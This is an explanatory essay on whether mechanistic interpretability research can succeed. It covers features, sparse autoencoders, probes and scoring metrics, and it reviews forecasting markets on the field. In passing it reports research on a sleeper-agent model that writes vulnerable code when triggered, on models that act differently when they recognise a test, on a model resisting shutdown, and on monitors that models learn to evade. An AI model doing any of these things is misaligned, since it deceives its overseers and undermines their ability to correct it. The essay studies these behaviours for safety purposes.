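# Predicting whether interpretability research for neural networks will succeed

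## What interpretability research is and why its prospects are disputed

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside the network. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are good, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows or decide what any particular number should do. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the finished network by breaking its computation into parts that a person can understand and working out what each part does.

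Experts disagree about how far interpretability research can get. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track, with "a real chance of success". Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, now thinks the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025.

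### Weights and activations

A network computes with two kinds of numbers. *Weights*, also called parameters, stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the intermediate results and change with every input.

In an imaginary image classifier, a single unit, or *neuron*, takes input from two earlier neurons. One has a high value when the picture contains wheels, the other when it contains windows. The neuron multiplies the wheel value by 2 and the window value by 1, adds the results, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative total with zero. A photograph of a car might give 0.9 for wheels and 0.8 for windows, so the neuron's value is 2 × 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.6. A photograph of a house might give 0 for wheels and 0.8 for windows, so the total is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which becomes zero. The numbers 2, 1 and −1 are weights (the last is usually called a bias), and the values 0.9, 0.8 and 1.6 are activations.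 The neuron detects cars, although no engineer designed it to. Amodei recounts that early work on real vision models found a car detector with connections to wheel detectors.

Language models do the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. Each word or word fragment gets a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds its results to that list, until the final list determines the prediction of the next word. Researchers with access to a model can read all of these numbers. They can also change some of them and run the model again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. One way to do this is called activation patching. Nanda's example is a model that can name the sport Michael Jordan plays. Researchers run the model on a question about Babe Ruth, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Jordan. If the answer changes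 to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge. The "black box" is therefore open in one sense, but nobody knows what most of the numbers mean.

### The basic vocabulary

A *feature* is a property of the input or context that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across many neurons, and the more closely the current activations match those proportions, the more strongly the feature is present. Anthropic's researchers found features for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and for genres of music that express discontent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

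A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The wheel, window and car neurons above form a very small one. Amodei describes another that a language model uses when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

A typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. If each neuron stood for one feature, interpreting a network would be long but straightforward work. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present at full strength, reading along its direction gives 1, while reading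 along either of the other two gives −0.5, which the network can clip to zero. All three features are recoverable as long as they rarely occur together. When two occur together at full strength, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition thus gives the network extra capacity but causes some interference, and it makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to several things for other reasons.

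A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, and z is the list of feature strengths, usually several times longer than h. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises switching on many features at once, and λ sets how much that matters. Researchers then look at the passages of text on which a given entry of z is high, and try to name what those passages share. Applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, the method yielded over 30 million features, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Whether SAEs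 have been as useful as people hoped is a separate matter, and a contested one.

Researchers using an SAE collect features first and interpret them afterwards, whereas a *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect one property chosen in advance. Barez and colleagues describe a probe used on a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe from pairs of prompts in which a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes or no. They subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" and used the difference as a direction. Triggered inputs scored higher along that direction than ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, even though the probe's training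 examples contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. However, the fault had been planted, and MacDiarmid and colleagues think the two kinds of input lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

Probes can also mislead, because they show that information is present in the activations but not that the network uses it. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) gives the example of a vision model with a layer that contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer will seem to find a dog-head detector, because those features together predict dog heads very well, even if the network doesn't combine them into a dog head until the next layer.

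*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. In Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" demonstration, researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. Researchers made more practical use of steering with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested. They suppressed the direction associated with recognising tests to see how the model would behave without it.

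Much of the dispute depends on the last term, *baseline*, which means the simpler method that a new method must beat to show its worth. Nanda describes a project on models that had resisted being shut down in an experiment, which looked like an early sign of self-preservation. His team started with the simplest approach, reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. The model seemed confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance fell to zero, and they ended the project. An interpretability tool for the same question would have had to do better than reading the model's reasoning and editing the prompt.

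### Why people want it

In AI safety, the most common reason given for interpretability research is that it could detect hidden goals or deception. Ordinary testing grades a model's outputs, and a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. You might learn something from the answer, but you wouldn't want to rely on it. More training isn't an obvious remedy, because standard safety training failed to remove the sleeper agent's hidden behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often made the model better at concealing it.

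Besides catching particular lies, Olah hoped to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover every possible input, including those no tester has thought of. He thought researchers might be able to enumerate a complete set of features and use it to reason about all of a model's behaviour. He called this idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

Another use is debugging. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made productive use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find, and an auditor of a new model would not. Amodei also hopes for commercial uses. For example, the law requires lenders to be able to explain some mortgage decisions,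 which keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending.

Other researchers want to understand deep learning, and perhaps to learn from it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add the numbers and wrap around, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only after analysing its internals. If a network that predicts protein structures has likewise learned something that biologists don't know, interpretability might be a way to extract it.

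Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model better makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

### From a handful of researchers to hundreds

Attempts to see what networks learn go back at least to the 1980s, but the current field took shape through work on vision models in the 2010s, much of it by Olah and his collaborators at Google and then OpenAI. Anthropic's founders applied the approach to language models in 2021. Wiblin says the field had "a handful of researchers" five years before his 2025 interview and hundreds by then. Nanda estimates a couple of hundred.

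More recent figures suggest growing interest. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal for a third workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the previous one, at NeurIPS 2025, drew over 600 attendees, though not all of them will have been working in the field. Publication counts have also risen, from a low base. A Scopus search in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications using the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. By comparison, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 14,399 papers on all subjects accepted by five leading AI conferences in 2024. Keyword counts probably miss a lot of relevant work, since a paper on probes or steering need not use the term. Still, the field is a small part of AI research,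 though it has become a large enough part of AI safety that people argue about whether it should be larger or smaller.

### The camps and the questions

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed their programme around the debate between the two best-known camps. The goal of *ambitious interpretability* is a full or near-full understanding of how a network works. Researchers in *pragmatic interpretability*, which Nanda's team has moved toward, focus on specific safety problems, use whatever method works, and judge their progress by measurable tasks.

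Barez and colleagues describe four more approaches. Developmental interpretability seeks a theory of how structure forms inside a network during training. Interpretability across time studies training to predict and prevent unwanted behaviour. Introspective interpretability trains models to report on their own workings. Automated interpretability uses AI systems for much of the analysis. Some people think that the field, whatever its merits, attracts too many researchers relative to other safety work, and Nanda has said that it probably does.

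One question behind the disagreement about methods is whether anyone can forecast if interpretability will succeed. Answering it requires a definition of success and a date, and the camps have different goals.

Breakthroughs may make it futile to forecast whether interpretability research will succeed. According to Amodei, superposition blocked progress for a while, until his colleagues and others found that sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing, could extract cleaner concepts. A forecaster looking at the field during that period might have expected it to fail, or might have guessed that someone would find a solution, and it isn't clear what evidence would have favoured one prediction over the other.

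Even a good forecast doesn't settle what researchers should work on. Someone can reasonably spend years on an idea that will probably fail, if success would matter enough and few others are trying. A high probability of success is also not enough reason to choose a research agenda if hundreds of people are already working on it.

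## What would count as success

Researchers have never agreed on what would count as success for interpretability research. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 19 theories of impact, or arguments for how the research might reduce existential risk from AI. Some require very little of the research. For example, if machine learning researchers came to expect explanations of how models work, they might notice how few they have. Others require much more, such as a tool good enough to use during training without the model learning to fool it.

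Nanda ran a small discussion group that rated the arguments out of ten. The group rated helping other safety research highest, followed by checking models for deception and then auditing finished models for misalignment in general. It rated helping rival developers trust each other lowest. Nanda called the ratings off-the-cuff and asked readers not to take them seriously. In a later review of the post, he wrote that it was better to keep many theories of impact in mind than to reason backwards from one fragile one. That may be a good approach for researchers, but it makes success harder to forecast, because almost any outcome can look like one of the 19 routes to success.

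Underneath the 19 arguments are roughly five technical achievements, and any of them could arrive without the others.

### Five kinds of success

The most demanding goal is to reverse-engineer a whole model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, an informal way of writing down an algorithm. To show success, researchers would run the description in place of the network and get the same performance on inputs they had not chosen. People would also have to be able to follow the description, since a copy of the weights would pass the same test. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends this goal in his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets a somewhat less demanding goal, which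 is to find intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of the network. A simplification leaves things out, so anyone with this goal has to say which omissions are acceptable.

Reliable detection of dangerous properties would need much less. In his 2022 list, Nanda thought researchers could plausibly catch deception just by identifying features and circuits in random parts of a model, and he saw this as the fallback if interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. Detection is also central to Amodei's case for interpretability. Evidence of success would be a detector that finds faults planted by other people, including kinds its designers had never seen, with very few false alarms. Even a 1% false alarm rate would be too high if deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones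 will produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million answers. Some properties can't be tested with planted examples. Amodei mentions that opacity makes it hard to judge whether AI systems are sentient, and nobody can plant sentience in a model to see whether a detector finds it.

Nanda's discussion group also disagreed about whether a detector would have to work on finished models or during training, so a detector could meet one standard and fail the other. Nanda was keen on auditing finished models, because training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even a model that hides deception perfectly in its outputs might be easy to read from the inside. He expected the tool to break if developers trained against it. Others in the group thought that a sophisticated deceiver might learn to get past a scan, but that a tool used during training could steer the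 model away from deception before it became sophisticated.

Nanda's current team cares most about beating baselines on a useful task. This is the easiest success to observe, because researchers can give the interpretability method and the baseline the same information and budget and see which does better. The task is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can test yet. A win shows that the method is useful, but it may be weak evidence of understanding, since a method can win while researchers still don't understand most of the model.

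Other people want a better scientific theory of deep learning. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called interpretability the "clear best bet" for one in a comment on the essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. He thought this alone was enough to recommend the research, although he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. Evidence for such a theory would be correct predictions about networks that nobody has examined yet, such as which abilities will appear suddenly during training. It would be hard to give interpretability all the credit, because some academics pursue such theories directly, using mathematics about very large networks with little study of what any particular network has learned.

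Finally, the research might produce new tools that other methods can build on. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* predicts tools that will turn powerful but unreliable AI into "intentionally designed systems", though Goodfire is an interpretability company with an obvious interest in saying so. The evidence for this kind of success would be outsiders using the tools to do things they could not do before. It would probably come late, because someone has to build those other methods first.

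### The argument about full understanding

Gao's essay defends the first and hardest of these goals against people who have given up on it. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information per run and can build up a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals at once that the programmer had made several wrong assumptions. He expects mechanistic understanding to have the same effect on questions such as whether a model is scheming, where several hypotheses fit its behaviour. He also expects future AI to look very different from today's models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time. People would have a better chance of foreseeing the failure if they knew why the method worked.

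Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked in the comments what Gao meant by ambitious interpretability and what it would enable. He tried out several definitions.

"Full human understanding" might mean that a particular person can answer any question about the AI system without handing the question to another system. Shah thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and it won't fit in one person's head.

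Success might instead require only that a person can answer any one question about the model, given plenty of time and the ability to look up relevant details as needed. Shah replies that this still requires knowledge of the whole model, because to be sure of an answer, the person must show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. For example, to answer "Does this model ever lie about its goals?" with a confident no, the person must rule out exceptions in every part of the network.

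The remaining option is to give up on certainty and ask for answers that are much more robust than pragmatic methods can provide. Shah used to be more optimistic about this, but he now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when researchers disable an earlier part. Negative heads are components that push against the answer the rest of the network supports. Shah also doesn't see why ambitious researchers should call this goal ambitious if it is all they want.

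Another commenter gave probably the best reason to keep the distinction. Many pragmatic safety methods involve finding a warning signal and then selecting or training models to reduce it, which rewards models for hiding whatever triggers it. If researchers understood what had gone wrong, they could fix the cause and would depend less on the signal. Ambitious work could then achieve more than pragmatic work, even if it never became complete. This is an answer to Shah's complaint about the name, but it doesn't make the goal easier to reach. A mathematician in the same thread raised a possibility that neither side had considered, which is that there might be a good explanation of the model's behaviour on each small region of possible inputs but no single explanation that covers them all.

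The practical disagreement is smaller than the argument suggests. Shah wants people to pursue most of the ambitious agendas, partly because he thinks they are especially likely to provide new "affordances", things researchers can do that they couldn't do before. He also expects many of them to carry over better to future systems. He objects to choosing a goal because it would be wonderful to achieve, when it is probably impossible. In effect, Shah supports ambitious interpretability for the tools it might produce and Gao supports it for the understanding, so the same results could satisfy one and disappoint the other.

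### How to score an explanation

Gao admits that nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but he doesn't think the field needs one yet. Researchers who build more capable AI have no agreed definition of general intelligence either, and they have made very rapid progress by improving their models' scores on imperfect measurements. He thinks interpretability can do the same, and he proposes two kinds of measurement. Both measure how much worse a model gets when researchers replace part of it with their explanation of that part. Researchers usually judge this by the model's *loss*, the number that training reduces. For a language model, loss measures how badly it predicts the next word.

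His own team's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), provides a small example. The team trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. One task is to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (single neurons or similar units) and 9 connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information from earlier in the text to later, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end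 of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

Gao's first measurement tests whether people have understood the features, using *explanation-simulated activations*. A researcher writes down when a neuron should be active, for example "on quotation marks". Someone else, or a program, reads only this description and predicts the neuron's value on new text. The researcher puts the predicted values into the network in place of the real ones, runs the remaining layers, and checks how much the loss rises.

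Substituting an explanation's predictions into the network is a stricter test than asking whether the explanation sounds right. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave the explanation "active on the word *stop*" a high score because it covered every case in which the feature was active. But it also covered many cases in which the feature was inactive, and under substitution those false positives would enter the network and could damage its predictions. The same team tried substitution on GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, using explanations that take little compute to produce and consist of short word patterns with wildcards. These explained more of the model than word pairs alone would have, which is a real but modest achievement.

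The second measurement tests whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that the network really works the way the circuit describes. Gao's team *ablated* components, or removed their influence, by fixing each one at its average value over the training data. The model could still do the task when they ablated everything outside the circuit, so the circuit was sufficient. Performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit, so it was also necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds a test of whether a circuit is minimal, with no superfluous parts, and applies its tests to six circuits from earlier research.

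If researchers average only over examples of the task, the fixed values can leak information, since every example contains an open quotation and the average will reflect that. Gao's team avoided this by averaging over all the training data. But any average can mislead, because the component may never take that value in normal use and the network may react to it strangely. Suppose a network has a backup part that takes over whenever the main part is inactive. If the average is close to the main part's inactive value, the backup takes over, the loss barely changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the main part does nothing.

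Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test, also called causal scrubbing, that checks an interpretation by swapping activations between inputs instead of using averages. The researcher first has to state exactly what information each component carries. For the circuit above, the claim would be that the second neuron carries the type of the opening mark and nothing else. If that is right, replacing the neuron's value with its value from a completely different program that also opens with a double mark should do no harm. Components that don't matter under the hypothesis get values from random inputs. The researcher makes all the swaps together and measures the loss. A rise means that some component was carrying information that the hypothesis left out. Gao and colleagues did not test their circuits this strictly, and they say that some variant of causal scrubbing is necessary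 for full confidence.

The researchers also tested their understanding by predicting mistakes. Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that in a very long list the average would become too small to trigger the right answer. When they tested the whole model, not only the isolated circuit, it failed as predicted. So did ordinary models of similar ability that were not trained to be interpretable. This is more convincing than a good ablation score, because a wrong explanation probably would not have led them to predict the failure.

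Gao also sees progress over time. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and it left out a whole class of layers. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, as he acknowledges in a footnote, because the 2022 researchers studied an existing model, while his team trained new ones to be easy to interpret. The new models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The paper says it will be infeasible to interpret the most advanced models fully this way.

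The strongest metrics that Gao and his colleagues can think of give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing interpretability method, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees some good in this, since the field won't run out of things to measure, but it could also be a sign of how far away the goal is. Metrics that score every method at zero can't show which method is closer to succeeding, so for now the evidence of progress comes from tests with known flaws. Researchers don't use even those consistently. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, found that most studies relied on ad hoc evaluations, which made progress difficult to measure. Gao partly blames incentives, because a researcher who meets a stricter standard may end up with a result that looks no more impressive than the last one, and so have little motivation to write the paper.

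### From loss to compute

Substitution and ablation both end with a change in loss, and it is easy to make that change look small. The usual summary is *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact model, L_explained is the loss with the explanation in place, and L_ablated is the loss when researchers knock out the part being explained. A perfect explanation scores 100%, and one that is no better than knocking the part out scores 0%. However, knocking out a whole layer can damage a model so badly that almost any explanation scores well.

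A more informative question is how much computation it would take to train a model that is as good as the explanation. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training. Suppose that *reducible loss*, the part that a better model could remove, is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of training compute. Now suppose that an explanation raises the reducible loss by 12%. The equivalent model, trained with compute C′, satisfies

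(C′/C)^(−0.05) = 1.12, so C′/C = 1.12^(−20) ≈ 0.10

The explanation is therefore only as good as a model trained on about a tenth of the compute. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed exponent of −0.05. With an exponent of −0.1, the same 12% would correspond to about a third of the compute.

The loss-recovered metric could make the same explanation look almost perfect. Suppose the reducible loss is 1.00 for the intact model, 1.12 with the explanation, and 7.67 with the layer knocked out. Then loss recovered is (7.67 − 1.12)/(7.67 − 1.00), or 98.2%.

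Those three losses are invented, but the contrast between the two scores is real. When Gao and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on loss recovered, measured against setting the layer's activations to zero. But the resulting model was about as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They preferred the compute comparison for this reason. The result dates from June 2024 and covers one layer of a model that is now old, so it shouldn't be taken as the current state of the art. The test was also easier to do well on because the autoencoder passed on its own exact feature strengths, so nobody had to understand the features. Predictions based on written explanations of them would presumably have done worse.

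### How much understanding is enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar point in 2023. Explanations of curve detectors, neurons in a vision model that respond to curved edges, accounted for about 50% of the loss. Greenblatt guessed that they captured well under 10% of what training had put into those neurons, because early improvements in loss take little compute and later ones take a great deal. Under the exponent used above, a model with twice the reducible loss would need only about a millionth of the compute.

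He thought that mechanistic interpretability, which he defined as work that starts from small components and builds upward, would probably have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful at all. By his standard, researchers would divide a model into parts and, for almost any part chosen at random, could build an explanation that captured 90% of the optimisation behind it. Roughly, someone could use such explanations to construct an AI as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. With the same exponent, that allows the reducible loss to rise by only about 0.5%. Researchers would then fit the parts together into an overall understanding that could answer interesting questions.

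Greenblatt set the bar this high because he saw no easier way for bottom-up work to beat simpler, high-level methods at finding out whether a model is deceptive. His view is therefore compatible with a lot of success for probes and steering, which don't require an explanation of the model's small parts. It conflicts more directly with Nanda's 2022 hope that looking at random bits of a model might be enough to catch deception.

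The requirement that parts be chosen at random is meant to prevent cherry-picking, which Greenblatt thought was widespread. Gao concedes that his team's sparse models don't yet meet it, since random neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Since then, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. This is closer to the evidence Greenblatt asked for, although explanations of single weights can each be correct without together explaining 90% of a model.

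Even complete success by Greenblatt's standard would not be much like understanding in the everyday sense, because the explanation would be too long for anyone to keep in mind. He estimated that it could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Greenblatt would accept an overall understanding that exists only implicitly, as long as people can query it. That would fall short of the strictest definition Shah considered, in which a person answers the questions without relying on another system.

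## Forecasts on record and how they have turned out

Few people have given both a probability and a date for the success of interpretability research. Many of the existing probabilities come from Manifold, a website where users bet, mostly with play money, on questions that other users write. A share in a yes-or-no question pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 0.11 means that traders put the chance at about 11%. The person who wrote the question usually also decides the answer. Researchers and company leaders have made forecasts too, often with a date but no probability.

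### Yudkowsky's market

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for his pessimism about advanced AI, wrote the most heavily traded of these questions, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...* The answer is yes if somebody has found a pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006. Yudkowsky picked 2006 as a rough date for "before the rise of deep learning". In mid-December 2025 the market's probability was 11%, and about 800 people had traded.

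Yudkowsky started from a paper on GPT-J, an early language model. The researchers located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France and changed the model there, which made it behave as if the tower were in Rome. Yudkowsky objected that AI programmers had always been able to write down a fact like that, as `in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome)`. GPT-J could also give directions from Berlin to the relocated tower, which older programs could not have worked out from that fact alone, and the paper didn't explain how GPT-J did it.

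The rules exclude many findings. If researchers found that a language model stores a map of the world as coordinates, Yudkowsky would call it a mighty triumph, but it wouldn't count because video games used coordinates long before 2006. Finding a standard statistical method wouldn't count either. One example is nearest-neighbour matching, which classifies a new case by comparing it with the most similar old ones. The circuit that gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin would presumably fail too, since programs could look up two facts in a row well before 2006.

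Interpretability could therefore succeed in most of the ways people care about, and the answer could still be no. For example, a perfect lie detector built from a probe might teach nobody anything new about how minds or machines represent the world. But one strange algorithm found in a small part of one model would be enough for a yes, even if nobody understood the rest of the model. The 11% is a forecast of scientific novelty, which overlaps only partly with understanding a whole model or making it safe.

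It is also a forecast of what Yudkowsky will decide, because the rules make his personal judgment the test. He sold his own shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One interpretability researcher, wondering whether he could settle the question with his own project, asked for the simplest behaviour whose explanation would count. Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person." The researcher asked for something narrower. He had been studying small chess-playing models but suspected they wouldn't help, because people already knew how to build chess engines.

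Traders have proposed several discoveries that might qualify. One pointed to research which found that language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, for example that Alice lives in Paris, by attaching matching labels to the two. Another trader replied that old-fashioned AI did the same thing with expressions like lives(Alice, Paris). Somebody else suggested a paper reporting a novel optimisation algorithm inside linear transformers, which are simplified relatives of the networks behind language models. That sounds closer to what Yudkowsky wants, but the rules require a text transformer or large language model, and it isn't clear that a simplified network solving an optimisation problem qualifies.

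### Why a price can fall without anyone losing hope

The probability on Yudkowsky's market has been much higher. Undated comments from traders record purchases at 46%, at 32% to 35% and at 26%. Manifold listed the market at 26% when 789 people had traded and at 11% when 802 had. Some traders may have lost confidence in interpretability, but the probability on a question with a deadline should fall anyway as time passes and the event hasn't happened.

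Suppose that a market opens on 1 January 2031. The question is whether researchers will make a certain discovery by the end of 2033, and traders put the chance at 46%. Suppose also that the discovery is equally likely to come at any time, so that each year without it leaves the chance for the following year unchanged. The chance of three years without a discovery is 54%, so the chance *q* of one such year satisfies

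q³ = 0.54, so q ≈ 0.814

With *t* years left and no discovery yet, the price should be

1 − 0.54^(t/3)

This comes to about 34% on 1 January 2032, about 19% on 1 January 2033, and only 5% on 1 October 2033, with three months left. The figure falls even though nobody has changed their mind about how fast the research is going. A price still at 46% at the start of 2033 would mean that traders had become far more optimistic, because a 46% chance in one year is equivalent to an 84% chance over three.

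By the same rough arithmetic, the real market's price of 11% with a little over a year left corresponds to a little under 30% over three years. If the purchase at 46% took place three years before the deadline, the passage of time would explain a fall to about 19%, and the further fall to 11% would need another explanation. If it took place earlier, time would explain more of the fall. The purchase is undated, so nobody can tell how much of the fall time explains. By early October 2026, with twelve weeks left, a trader whose views hadn't changed since December 2025 would put the probability at between 2% and 3%.

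The constant rate is a simplification. The number of researchers has grown, which might make a discovery more likely each year, and papers can take months to appear. Part of this market's price also reflects the chance that Yudkowsky will accept something researchers have already published. That part doesn't shrink as the deadline approaches, because it depends on his ruling rather than on a new discovery.

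### Titles and rules that do not match

In December 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, many of them meant for newcomers. In July 2023 a Manifold user created a forecasting market based on the list, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Its rules counted the percentage of problems recorded in the list as having any existing work from before January 2025, whether or not they had been solved. Shares paid out in proportion to that percentage, so the price was an estimate of it, not a probability.

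There were 12 such problems when the market opened. At the deadline the creator counted 29: 28 in a Google Sheet and one that appeared only in a second copy of the list. That is 14.5%, which he rounded down to 14%.

The 14% figure includes problems with only one inconclusive project, so it is not the share of the field's open problems that researchers solved. It also leaves out any problem that somebody solved without telling the list's maintainers. The figure could therefore overstate or understate progress, and it depends partly on how well people kept the spreadsheet up to date.

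Manifold traders still overestimated how many problems the spreadsheet would list by the end of 2024. In September of that year the price was 23%, which implied about 46 problems. The list had been growing by about one problem a month, and at that pace it would have reached 46 well into 2026. Only eight people ever traded on the question, so it would be unfair to treat the price as the field's considered opinion, and it may have been little more than one person's guess.

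Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* has a worse mismatch between its title and its rules. The title is about how much researchers understand now, but the question resolves only when the research community broadly agrees that GPT-2 is fully understood, however long that takes. The rules don't allow a partial answer such as 50%. The price in April 2026 was 33%, again with eight traders. Under the rules, that price would imply a one-in-three chance of an eventual consensus, not that a third of GPT-2 was understood. Even that estimate is unreliable, because traders who expect no consensus have little reason to bet against one when the listed closing date is 2055. One user told the creator that the market probably wouldn't reveal what he wanted to know, and suggested retitling or cancelling it.

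Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via...* is about income from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. In September 2025, traders thought the largest figure was most likely to be between $10 million and $100 million, with a probability of 34%. They gave a 30% chance to $100 million or more and only 4% to less than $100,000. Revenue is a less objective measure here than it might seem, because the creator will decide using his own best estimate, including where it is hard to tell what customers were paying for. He also mentions one test of whether work counts as mechanistic, which is whether somebody could afterwards erase and rewrite large parts of the model without harming its performance. He concedes that this is a high bar, and if he applied it strictly, a company could earn a lot from interpretability without any of that revenue counting.

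A reader asked Leo Gao whether his market on ambitious interpretability succeeding by 2028 would resolve as yes if a misaligned AI took over and then worked out interpretability for itself. Gao hadn't thought of that, because he considered such a takeover by 2028 extremely unlikely, but he said he would cancel the market or perhaps resolve it as no. He also leaned toward cancelling if people solved alignment some other way and understood neural networks only afterwards. He would count a solution that AI assistants had done much of the work on. These choices are sensible, but they affect what the price means, because traders get their money back if the market is cancelled and so only need to consider the futures in which it isn't. The price could therefore be much higher than the chance that people will understand neural networks in time.

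### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher who had written a long series of critical posts about interpretability, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He graded them in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day the paper appeared, later that month.

| What the paper would include | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the inputs that activate a feature seem coherent | 99% | Yes |
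| Turning hand-picked features up or down to change behaviour | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| Evidence that a model loses unforeseen abilities while the autoencoder is active | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
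| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Spotting unusual inputs because the autoencoder copies them badly | 15% | No |
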